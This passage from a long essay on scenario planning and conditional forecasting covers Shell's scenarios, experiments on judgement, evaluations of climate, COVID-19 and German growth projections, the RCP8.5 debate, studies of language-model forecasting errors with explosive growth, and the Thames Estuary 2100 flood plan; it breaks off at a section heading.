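The war was not predetermined, but Wack's distinction still holds up fairly well. Arab producers had also tried an embargo during the 1967 war, and it did little damage because other countries had oil to spare. By 1973 those countries no longer had spare oil. The estimate of 10 to 15 years also looks about right, since the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

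It is harder to say what Shell gained from being prepared. Wack reports that the company decentralised further because it expected the shock to affect each country differently, and so adjusted faster to the turbulence that followed. Harvard Business Review's editors add in their introduction to his article that Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, before a glut brought prices down, while its competitors were still stockpiling. But Wack also says that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts. By then managers at every oil company could see that the world had changed, so Shell's advantage would have to be that it responded faster, and Wack doesn't measure how much faster.

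Popular accounts make stronger claims for Shell's scenario planning. According to Mind Tools, a management training site, Shell rose from seventh to second most profitable oil company in a single year. But oil prices quadrupled that year, and profits depended on how much crude each company owned and where, so we can't tell from Shell's ranking alone whether its planning raised its profits.

Fosbrook calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's success questionable, and traces much of the legend to business publishing. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote the best-known portrait of Wack as a visionary and ghostwrote books by two other Shell planners. Michael Jefferson, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, all former Shell planners, have called it an urban legend that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the crises of 1973 and 1979. Wilkinson and Kupers wrote in the Harvard Business Review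 (2013) that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, thinks this goes too far. He argues from Wack's papers and British government archives that the forecasts did influence Shell and that the scenarios also shaped the response of Edward Heath's government. But he notes that other oil companies were warning governments too, and Andersson mentions a BP study that foresaw producers restricting supply. These other warnings make it hard to credit scenarios in particular for Shell's anticipation of the shock.

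The archives also show that Shell cared how governments read its scenarios. It wanted consumer countries to save energy, partly to weaken the producing countries' bargaining position, and it wanted governments to leave the market alone. Andersson sees the scenarios largely as a means of influencing governments and the public. Officials who received them got serious analysis, but also an oil company's argument against regulation.

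Shell kept using scenario planning, but senior leaders took more ownership of the later scenarios. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) describes these scenarios as perhaps less farsighted but far more influential. Even so, Kleiner concedes in his admiring profile of Wack in strategy+business that Shell, like most companies, had difficulty turning scenarios into decisions.

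### The method that consultants teach

Peter Schwartz, a former head of Shell's scenario team, set out a procedure for general use in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), and versions of it are now standard. To illustrate the steps, suppose a government has to decide whether to build a large public data centre for AI research.

The planners begin with this focal decision and a period, say ten years. They list the driving forces that could affect it, such as chip supply, electricity prices, algorithmic progress, export rules and demand from universities. They then sort these forces into three groups. Some are close to predetermined and belong in every scenario, such as the years it takes to connect a big site to the power grid. Others matter little. The rest are the critical uncertainties, which are both important and hard to predict. The planners choose two of these, describe two opposite outcomes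 for each, and cross them to make a grid.

| | Foreign chips stay available | Exporters restrict chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading research needs ever more compute** | The centre is useful but needs constant upgrades | A centre equipped early is a scarce asset |
| **New methods sharply cut the compute needed** | Cheap private computing makes the centre redundant | A small centre is enough |

Next they write a narrative for each box, explaining who did what between now and then. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria for scenarios. Each should be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

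The planners then test each option in each future. Building the whole centre at once does well in the top right box and badly in the bottom left. A more robust plan might be to secure the site and the grid connection now and buy the chips in batches. Finally, the planners choose indicators, such as refusals of export licences or the compute needed to match last year's best model, and decide what level of each would lead them to make or cancel the next purchase.

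This grid is built like Wack's French one, which he considered a failure. He used such exploratory scenarios to learn about a system, then did the slower work of finding out what was predetermined. A workshop that stops at the grid skips the step he thought mattered most. The two axes may also be connected, since a chip shortage can push researchers towards methods that need less compute, but the grid gives all four boxes equal space.

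A two-by-two scenario grid has only four boxes, but ten yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 combinations. Planners who use the grid fix or ignore eight of the ten before writing the scenarios. One response is morphological analysis, which combines more factors and discards the inconsistent combinations.

Organisations can also carry out every step of scenario planning without letting it affect their decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some showed that it had changed their investments, business model or handling of risk.

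Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote scenarios that allowed for commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought companies were unlikely to carry people into space. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced their existing assumptions. In 2020 SpaceX, a private company, flew NASA astronauts to the space station. The researchers, one of whom had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, argue that the exercise still did some good, because the centre later formed alliances and partnerships like those the scenarios had suggested. But NASA might have formed them anyway once companies had rockets to offer.

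### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Case studies can't show what would have happened without the scenarios, so experiments should be more informative. The results least favorable to scenario planning come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of how well experts forecast politics. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed non-specialists how likely various futures were for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and in a similar exercise for Japan. They gave probabilities before and after working through scenarios that divided the broad outcomes into more specific ones. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the separate futures, so that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

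Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert first gives Canada a 70 percent chance of staying united and a 30 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then considers three ways each could happen:

| Outcome | First estimate | Estimates for three specific paths | Total after the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Canada breaks up | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.55 |
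| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.40 |

The six estimates cannot all be right, though each looks modest, because they add up to 1.4. If the expert paid these prices for six bets, each worth $1 if its path came true, they would spend $1.40 and collect at most $1. Dividing every estimate by 1.4 corrects the total, but the chance of a breakup becomes 0.55 ÷ 1.4, or 39 percent. That is nine points above the original 30 percent, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

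Specific stories are easier to imagine than broad categories, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as likely. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, inflated their probability estimates the most because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true. They had otherwise forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explain events by one big idea.

Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised the probability of a breakup made their forecast worse. That is a harsh test, though, because Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent in the 1995 referendum. The probabilities that added up to more than one are stronger evidence, since they would be wrong whether or not Canada broke up.

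Wack's three miracles made a future seem less likely because all three had to happen, and each added condition lowers the probability. Tetlock's participants were considering alternative ways an outcome could happen, and each one gave them another reason to believe in it. To use scenarios without inflating probabilities, a planner can ask what else would have to be true for each story, including the one in which little changes.

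Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of decision-making who had worked with Shell's planners, published more encouraging experiments in 1993. He asked students for ranges that they were fairly sure contained some uncertain quantity, and their ranges were generally wider with scenarios than without. This is probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow, and those that should contain the truth nine times in ten often contain it far less often. But Schoemaker measured only whether scenarios made people less confident. To test accuracy, he would also have had to count how often the wider ranges contained the right answer.

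Schoemaker and Tetlock may well have observed the same effect in different people. Imagining unusual futures makes them seem more likely, and whether that helps depends on a person's initial estimate. Suppose some kind of disruption happens 15 percent of the time, and one manager puts the chance at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. A scenario exercise that adds ten points to both estimates moves the first manager to 12 percent, which is nearly right, and the second to 40 percent, which is further off than before. Shell's managers in 1972, who took growth for granted, were probably like the first manager, while people who already spend their days thinking about upheaval are more like the second.

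Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested decisions as well as beliefs, in an experiment with about 250 management students. They studied framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains rather than losses. Students who used scenario planning on a business problem showed less of this bias and reported better decisions. The experimenters could observe the reduction in bias in the students' choices, but they relied on the students' own opinions for decision quality. People who have just completed a thorough process may feel better about a decision whether or not it is good.

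Studies of companies measure real business results but lack random assignment. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared British water companies and IT consultancies that did and did not use scenarios. They found some association between scenario use and financial performance, but the results were mixed and the samples were small. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) assessed how well large firms' foresight matched their needs in 2008 and then examined their finances in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33 percent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as much.

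The study measured actual outcomes, and it assessed firms' preparation seven years beforehand, so success in 2015 could not have coloured the assessment. But foresight in this study included much more than scenarios, such as scanning for new technology. Well-managed firms with money to spare can also afford to do both foresight and everything else well, so foresight may not explain their success.

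The wider literature does not settle whether scenario planning works. Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023) reviewed the existing reviews and found that researchers disagree about the types of scenario planning and about what counts as effectiveness. Results are therefore hard to combine, because one study may count a changed belief as success and another a satisfied participant. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, which reviews how well the method corrects narrow framing, bias and mistaken ideas about causes, also finds weaknesses. Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker, write of the method's "proven advantages" while calling it "somewhat elusive to define and measure", and these claims are hard to reconcile. The experiments support the claim that scenarios change what people believe and how sure they are, but none shows that organisations using scenarios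 make decisions that turn out better.

### Joining scenarios to scored questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article, Tetlock and the foresight researcher Peter Scoblic proposed keeping scenarios and combining them with forecasting. Scenario planners can imagine a surprise but have no good way to tell whether it is becoming more likely. Forecasters can be accurate about the next year or so, as Tetlock's teams had shown in a tournament for American intelligence agencies, but only on questions somebody thought to ask.

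Scoblic and Tetlock propose that planners write a set of scenarios and work backwards from each to early signs that it is coming. The planners turn these signs into clusters of precise questions with dates. Many forecasters then give probabilities, and a scoring rule compares these with what happens. As the probabilities change, officials can see which future the world is heading towards and adjust their plans before it arrives.

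Suppose officials give a type of future that worries them a 25 percent chance. They think a certain treaty has a 60 percent chance of collapsing by next year if that future is on its way, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance of collapse is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30 percent. If the treaty collapses, the chance of that future doubles to 50 percent. If the treaty still stands but forecasters raise their estimate of its collapse from 30 to 45 percent, the chance of that future rises only to about 30 percent. Officials need several such questions, which must not all measure the same thing, before they have much reason to change course.

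The scores also cover only part of the reasoning. They will show whether forecasters were right about the treaty, but not whether 60 and 20 percent were the right figures for connecting it to the distant future, because that future may be decades away and will happen only once. A group could have an excellent record on short-term questions that reveal little about the distant future. Forecasters who build conditional trees try to identify the most informative questions.

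Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began a pilot along these lines in 2020. On its public platform, Foretell, it broke broad questions about technology and security into measurable trends, asked a crowd to forecast them, and combined the forecasts into indices. The pilot showed that the procedure is workable, but it did not test whether officials who had the indices made better decisions than officials who had only the scenarios, and that comparison is necessary to evaluate the proposal.

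Abdelwahed and colleagues ran a more basic test, checking whether a set of scenarios included what later happened. Their program, Polyscene, generates every sequence of events that its rules allow, up to a fixed length. They started it from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and set the limit at five events. In the resulting scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and all three were between pairs in that group of five. Picking five pairs at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time.

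A similar exercise on shipping included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The shipping result is less impressive because the outcomes were as general as "route closed" and "ships diverted". Both exercises started from 2021 data, but the researchers published the program in 2026, so they could have known what it needed to find when they wrote its rules. They could remove that doubt by publishing a set of scenarios now and checking it in 2031.

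## Climate, epidemic and economic models: scoring a conditional forecast

Evaluators mostly check a set of scenarios by asking whether any of them resembled what happened. They can test a projection more strictly, by replacing its assumed inputs with the actual values and then judging the model. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, for climate, COVID-19 and economic growth.

### Premise error and model error

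Suppose a projection misses. The evaluator runs the same model again with the inputs that actually occurred, and now has three numbers: the original projection, the rerun and the outcome. The premise error is the gap between the projection and the rerun, which differ only in their inputs. The model error is the gap between the rerun and the outcome, which remains even with the right inputs. Together they make up the whole miss:

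projection − outcome = (projection − rerun) + (rerun − outcome)

A rerun requires a working version of the original model, but an old model may survive as little more than a graph in a journal. The evaluator can then rescale the projection using a rule for how the output depends on the input. The simplest rule is that the output rises in proportion to the input.

In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published three projections of global warming, and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. Its main input was forcing, a measure of how much greenhouse gases and other influences change the balance between the energy the earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, calculated that Scenario B overestimated warming by 2017 by about 54 percent,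 and the growth in forcing by 27 percent.

On a scale where the actual warming is 100, the projection is 154. If warming is proportional to forcing, the right inputs would have lowered the projection to 154 ÷ 1.27, or about 121. The premise error is then 33 and the model error 21. The 21 probably overstates the model error, because Hansen's figures were for air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperature over the oceans. Using water temperature there lowers a model's warming trend by about 7 percent, which would reduce the model error to roughly 13.

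The split depends slightly on the order of the corrections. An evaluator who fixed the model first would get 27 for each error, because the two errors multiply (1.27 × 1.21 is about 1.54) and their overlap has to be counted as part of one or the other.

### Climate projections since 1970

Hausfather and colleagues applied the same idea to 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected with actual warming, ignoring the inputs. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations, meaning the difference was within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little. They then compared warming per unit of forcing, and 14 of the 17 were consistent.

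This is a good record, especially for the models of the early 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling. But the rise from 10 to 14 overstates what the correction achieved, because nobody knows the actual forcing exactly, so the corrected test has wider margins of error and is easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

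The average stayed the same because some projections did better after correction and others did worse:

| Projection | Skill on warming alone | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First report of the UN's climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

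Mitchell's projection was nearly perfect, but partly for the wrong reasons. His model was too sensitive because, like several modellers of the time, he assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing immediately, when the oceans delay the response. He also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so his forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at temperatures would have ranked his model far above Hansen's.

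Rescaling doesn't work for Hansen's Scenario C because it assumes that warming is proportional to the change in forcing. In that scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the world keeps warming as the oceans respond to earlier forcing. Warming per unit of new forcing then looks too high, so the model fails the test in Scenario C even though the same model passes in A and B. The fault is in the test, and rerunning the model instead of rescaling its forecast would avoid it.

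Most of the excess warming in Hansen's projections and the 1990 report came from the inputs, though critics have often cited both as proof that climate models exaggerate. Hansen's scenarios A and B included too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the CFCs that governments agreed in 1987 to cut to protect the ozone layer. Most of the modellers also overestimated how much carbon dioxide there would be. These are premises about what governments, farms and factories will do, which physicists have no special ability to forecast.

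The method suits climate because the physics did not change between 1970 and 2017. In their 2014 slides, *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, van Vuuren and Riahi distinguish geophysical uncertainty, where past relationships also hold in the future, from socio-economic uncertainty, where the response depends on people. When a model includes people, supplying the right inputs may not be enough.

### COVID-19 scenarios in the United States

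Epidemic projections depend on how people behave. In December 2020, American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to project the pandemic months ahead, further than ordinary forecasters thought they could predict. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023), Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, many of whom had taken part in the Hub, compared 14 published rounds of its projections with what happened.

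In nearly every round, the organisers consulted health officials and built four scenarios from a two-by-two grid, such as high or low vaccine uptake crossed with a more transmissible or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on all four scenarios. They submitted probabilities for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks, and the organisers combined these into one projection per scenario. The organisers did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

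The organisers usually meant the two levels of each uncertainty to bracket the truth. For example, levels of 70 and 80 percent for vaccine uptake would bracket an actual uptake of 76 percent. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the uncertainties against data, and the levels bracketed the truth for 14 of them. This suggests the organisers were fairly good at setting ranges for uncertainties they had thought of.

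New variants were the main reason the scenarios became obsolete. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. That count excludes another round, which the Omicron variant made obsolete before the organisers could release it. The organisers took five weeks on average to publish projections after finalising the scenarios, so part of each scenario's useful life had passed by publication.

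From early 2022 the organisers used one side of the grid for new variants in general, defined by how well they escaped immunity. No later variant invalidated this broader premise, partly because nobody could check it. There were no data on how far the new variants actually escaped immunity, so the evaluators had to treat every level of escape as realistic.

To judge the models separately from the premises, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant. Within the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to reality, which left 31 percent of the material. They did not rerun or rescale anything, but they suggest that rerunning the models with the actual inputs might be a better test.

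In the weeks the evaluators kept, the combined projection had 46 percent less error for cases, 39 percent less for hospital admissions and 58 percent less for deaths than a forecast that current levels would continue. The error score penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges. Forecasts made only four weeks ahead did better still, though they could draw on far more recent data. But the evaluators chose the best scenarios with hindsight, which gave the projections an advantage the four-week forecasts did not have.

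The combined projections were also overconfident. Their 95 percent ranges contained the true outcome about 79 percent of the time. Howerton and colleagues call this "near target levels", which understates the problem, since the outcome fell outside the ranges about four times as often as it should have. A typical single team's ranges contained the outcome only around 40 percent of the time, so combining the teams' projections helped a great deal. Hospitals most need warning of increases, but even the combined projections predicted only 24 percent of the increases in cases, admissions and deaths.

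The scenarios closest to reality produced the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that wrong premises were not the main problem. In the summer of 2021, the organisers' assumed range for the Delta variant's transmissibility included the true value, but the models still got the size and timing of its wave wrong and scored worse than in any other period. The link between transmissibility and the outcome had changed because vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta behaved differently from earlier viruses, and people changed their habits during a lull in cases.

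A stated premise can also be too vague to determine the result. In one later round, the organisers specified how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but not how it declined over time. Some models were very sensitive to the shape of that decline, and the teams' projections diverged widely.

Two rounds of the Hub's projections still informed the September 2022 decision to recommend a new booster for a wide age range. Officials needed to know how much outcomes would differ with and without the booster campaign, and a model can get this difference roughly right even if its projections for both scenarios are wrong. Howerton and colleagues did not test the difference, which would be hard to do because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

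### German growth forecasts

Economic forecasts also depend on assumptions about the outside world, though forecasters rarely present them as conditional. For *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected 1,390 forecasts of German economic growth that 12 institutions made for 1992 to 2018. For about 620 of these, they also found the forecaster's assumptions about world trade, the oil price and the dollar exchange rate.

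Engelke and colleagues had no access to the forecasters' models, and much of the forecasting relied on judgement that nobody could rerun, so they looked for a statistical relationship between the squared error of each growth forecast and the squared errors of its three assumptions. The assumption errors statistically accounted for over 75 percent of the variation in the forecast errors. They then estimated that perfect assumptions would have reduced the typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points.

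The error fell by about a quarter, from 1.52 to 1.13, which is much less than the 75 percent figure. Squaring explains part of the gap, since the fall is 45 percent in squared terms. The two results also come from different calculations. The 75 percent comes from a simple regression on the three assumption errors alone. For the 1.13, Engelke and colleagues also allowed for the year, the institution and how far ahead the forecast looked. Once they allowed for the year, the estimated effect of errors about world trade fell by more than half.

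Much of the result comes from a single regime change that nearly everyone missed. In 2009, after the financial crisis, world trade collapsed and the German economy shrank by more than 5 percent. Forecasts for 2009 are only 6 percent of the sample, but leaving them out reduces the estimated effect of trade errors by about two thirds.

It also doesn't show that errors in the assumptions caused the errors in the forecasts. A forecaster who failed to foresee the crisis would have been wrong about both trade and German growth for that reason, so correcting the trade figure alone might not have fixed the growth forecast. In a follow-up paper, *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) tried to isolate the effect of one institution's errors by using the other institutions' errors. They found that the simpler method had understated the importance of world trade,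 while the effect of the oil price remained unclear. But all the institutions faced the same crisis, so this approach does not seem a safe way to rule out a common cause.

Despite these doubts, the German evidence is consistent with Ascher's finding that core assumptions matter more than technique. Knowing which institution made a forecast added almost nothing to the explanation of its error. But even with perfect assumptions, the typical error would have been more than a percentage point, in an economy that grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year.

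### Should scenarios have probabilities?

A modeller can publish good conditional projections without saying which condition to expect. In its 2000 report on future emissions, the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, offered 40 scenarios and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people need to know how likely warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nebojsa Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

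The argument for probabilities, as IPCC (2007) later summarised it, is that decision-makers will assign them anyway. If experts refuse, officials will rely on their own guesses, without experts' techniques for controlling known biases. This argument soon proved right when, in 2001, climate modellers who wanted the odds of different temperatures treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting is a strong claim about the future, and it depends on how many scenarios of each kind teams happen to contribute. A team that adds two more high-emission scenarios makes high emissions look more probable.

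The EDHEC Climate Institute argued in May 2025 that investors need probabilities for climate scenarios, because an asset's price is the discounted value of its expected income, and nobody can calculate an expected value without probabilities. Users of ordinary financial scenarios can estimate the odds themselves from decades or centuries of data, but they have no comparable history for climate.

Opponents of assigning probabilities to emissions appeal to "deep uncertainty", in which experts do not know or agree on the right model or how its parts interact. A probability for emissions in 2100 would then look more precise than the knowledge behind it. The IPCC made a similar point in 2000 about omissions, which it called impossible in principle to quantify. Emissions also depend on choices, including those of ministers who read the report, so any estimate of how likely high emissions are has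 to include a guess about what ministers will do.

This last objection is a good reason to reject a single overall probability, but it does not rule out all probabilities. Experts can estimate one range of emissions under existing laws and another under a carbon tax, and leave the choice to the minister. They can also assign probabilities to ranges, since any one detailed storyline has almost no chance of coming true. Deep uncertainty is a harder objection to answer, because even very wide ranges may leave out possibilities nobody has thought of.

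### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

When a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, people can treat the highest one as the default. In 2011 climate researchers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It assumes a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and it leads to more than 4°C of warming by the end of the century. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual" and presented the damage under it as what would happen if governments did nothing more.

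The label turned a conditional projection into nearly an unconditional forecast. Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which is more than some estimates of total recoverable coal. Roger Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, puts warming under current policies at 2 to 3°C by 2100. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* compares emissions in the scenarios with emissions in many runs of models of the economy and energy use. In this comparison, the successor to RCP8.5 is unlikely for the second half of the century.

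Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5, also in 2020, by pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 percent of the pathway. They argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020 and most of the coal in RCP8.5 comes later. A better defence is that planners need to know about unlikely bad outcomes. For example, thawing soils might release more carbon than expected and bring concentrations close to RCP8.5 even if people emitted less than the pathway assumes. Modellers also find it easier to distinguish the effects of warming from ordinary variation in the weather when the warming is large.

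These are good reasons to run the scenario, but they do not justify its name. An engineer can test a dam against RCP8.5 without thinking that scenario likely. But if an economist calculates the benefit of a climate treaty by subtracting the damage under the treaty from the damage under RCP8.5, the result is correct only if RCP8.5 is what would happen without the treaty.

The label may have been more reasonable in the 2000s, when coal use was growing fast and solar power was still expensive. Authors who kept using it after growth in coal use had slowed and solar had become cheap showed something like assumption drag. Hausfather and Peters wanted experts to attach best-estimate probabilities to the scenarios. Others replied that a single set of probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments later. Much the same disagreement had arisen in 2001.

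### Language models and explosive growth

Forecasters increasingly use language models to produce probabilities. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger reported that more capable models were slower to detect that a premise was about to fail when forecasting quantities that grow explosively and may then stop. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and compared each model's accuracy with its general capability as measured by a range of benchmarks.

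The models received the early part of a series and predicted five percentiles for later values, from the 10th to the 90th. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, where +1 would mean that the more capable model was always more accurate and −1 that it was always less accurate.

| Task | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Populations, treasuries and the like in Freeciv, a strategy game | +0.67 for the nearest dates, −0.42 for the furthest |
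| Simulated epidemics that an intervention ends | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth that ends in a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years on from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–62 | +0.64 at two weeks, −0.41 at 20 weeks |

The more capable models did better on the straight-line series, which also crash, so a crash alone does not cause the problem. The crash has to follow accelerating growth. Influenza, which rises less steeply than measles, did not produce the problem either.

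The errors were concentrated in the upper tail. The more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow accelerating growth, while their 10th percentile hardly moved. When growth stopped, the 90th percentile was far above the outcome. In severe measles seasons, the raised 90th percentile was closer to the actual peak, and a hospital planner might accept some false alarms in exchange. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, however, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but continued the trend anyway and gave median estimates about seven million times too high.

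Yes-or-no questions can miss this failure. Suppose two models each give a 40 percent chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, but one has its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 5 million. If 500 people fall ill, both get the same score on the yes-or-no question, although the second forecast was far worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, the more capable models did better (+0.45). Merrill and colleagues point out that the usual tests of language models' forecasting consist of such questions and so would miss the problem.

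Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed results. When given the country and the starting date, the more capable models became better at forecasting COVID-19 than the less capable ones. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, even though the models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

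To find out what drives the effect, Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both greater size and this training made forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. The training increased the error at least tenfold in 41 percent of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger.

The results do not show how often language models fail like this in ordinary use. Merrill and colleagues chose the housing, COVID-19 and hyperinflation data because growth had stopped in them. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season, severe or not. Most of the tests also limited the models to minimal reasoning, although in the Freeciv games the effect was stronger among models that reasoned at length. The trend may not extend to the more capable models released since.

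The forecasting company FutureSearch has described similar lapses on yes-or-no questions that did not involve explosive growth. Its *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* recounts how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 95 percent chance that the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again before the end of 2025. The EU had amended them every two or three months that year, but the September package was a complete overhaul ahead of an October deadline and left little to amend. The agent noted this in its reasoning but still based its forecast on the earlier pattern, and no amendment came. FutureSearch picked its examples from known failures, so they do not show how common the mistake is.

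In both the Brazilian and the Iranian forecasts, the model identified the premise that was about to fail but gave it almost no weight. Asking for one forecast if the premise holds, another if it fails, and the probability that it holds might prevent this, but Merrill and colleagues did not test this approach. It would be worth testing before using a language model to forecast AI growth, which has also been explosive and could also stop.

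## The Thames Estuary plan: choosing robust actions and setting triggers

Climate modellers can publish a range of sea levels without giving odds, but someone still has to decide how high to build a wall and when to start. In London that is mainly the job of the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England. Its 2012 plan, Thames Estuary 2100, set out what to do as the sea reaches different levels, so that the plan would not depend on one forecast of when the sea will reach them.

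### What protects London

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London, has been in service since 1982. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people. The walls upstream are high enough for ordinary high tides. When the Agency expects a higher one, usually because a storm is pushing water in from the North Sea, it closes the Barrier. The Barrier doesn't protect the land downstream, so the walls there have to be high enough for storm tides.

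As the sea rises, storm tides get higher, and more of the everyday tides become high enough to require closing the Barrier. Each closure blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the Environment Agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, based on advice from the Barrier's operators and reliability studies by outside engineers. A fact sheet from the London Climate Change Partnership (2021) gives two further limits, both for a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The Agency must finish its improvements before that tide would exceed 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, or 6.5 metres at the Barrier. Both heights are measured from the zero level on British maps, which is close to mean sea level.

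### Pathways and lead times

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that the planners worked from an estimate that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but wanted a plan they could adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres at once would waste money in most futures, but building only for 90 centimetres would be dangerous if the sea rose further. Either mistake would be hard to correct, because barriers last for generations and the money spent on them can't be recovered.

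They therefore drew up several pathways, which are sequences of actions for the rest of the century. They ruled some out because of cost, environmental damage, obstruction of shipping or poor protection. According to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021), the four that remained all began in the same way, so the Agency could start work without knowing which it would need. The pathways separate when the Agency has to decide whether to upgrade the existing Barrier, use marshes to store flood water, or build a new barrier further downstream.

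*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper about the plan, describes how the planners put a decision point ahead of each piece of work, to allow for its lead time. The arithmetic, in its simplest form, is:

trigger level = limit − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier will work until the sea has risen another 50 centimetres, and that a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during those 30 years, so the planners must start on the replacement by the time it has risen 35 centimetres, which will take 70 years. At 10 millimetres a year, they must start by 20 centimetres, which will take only 20 years. Above about 17 millimetres a year, they should already have started.

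The limit is the same in every case, and only the date changes. Similarly, when projections change, the Agency moves the deadlines for its real walls but keeps the heights it has set for each phase. It still needs a forecast of the rate of sea-level rise to know when to start.

### What the reviews changed

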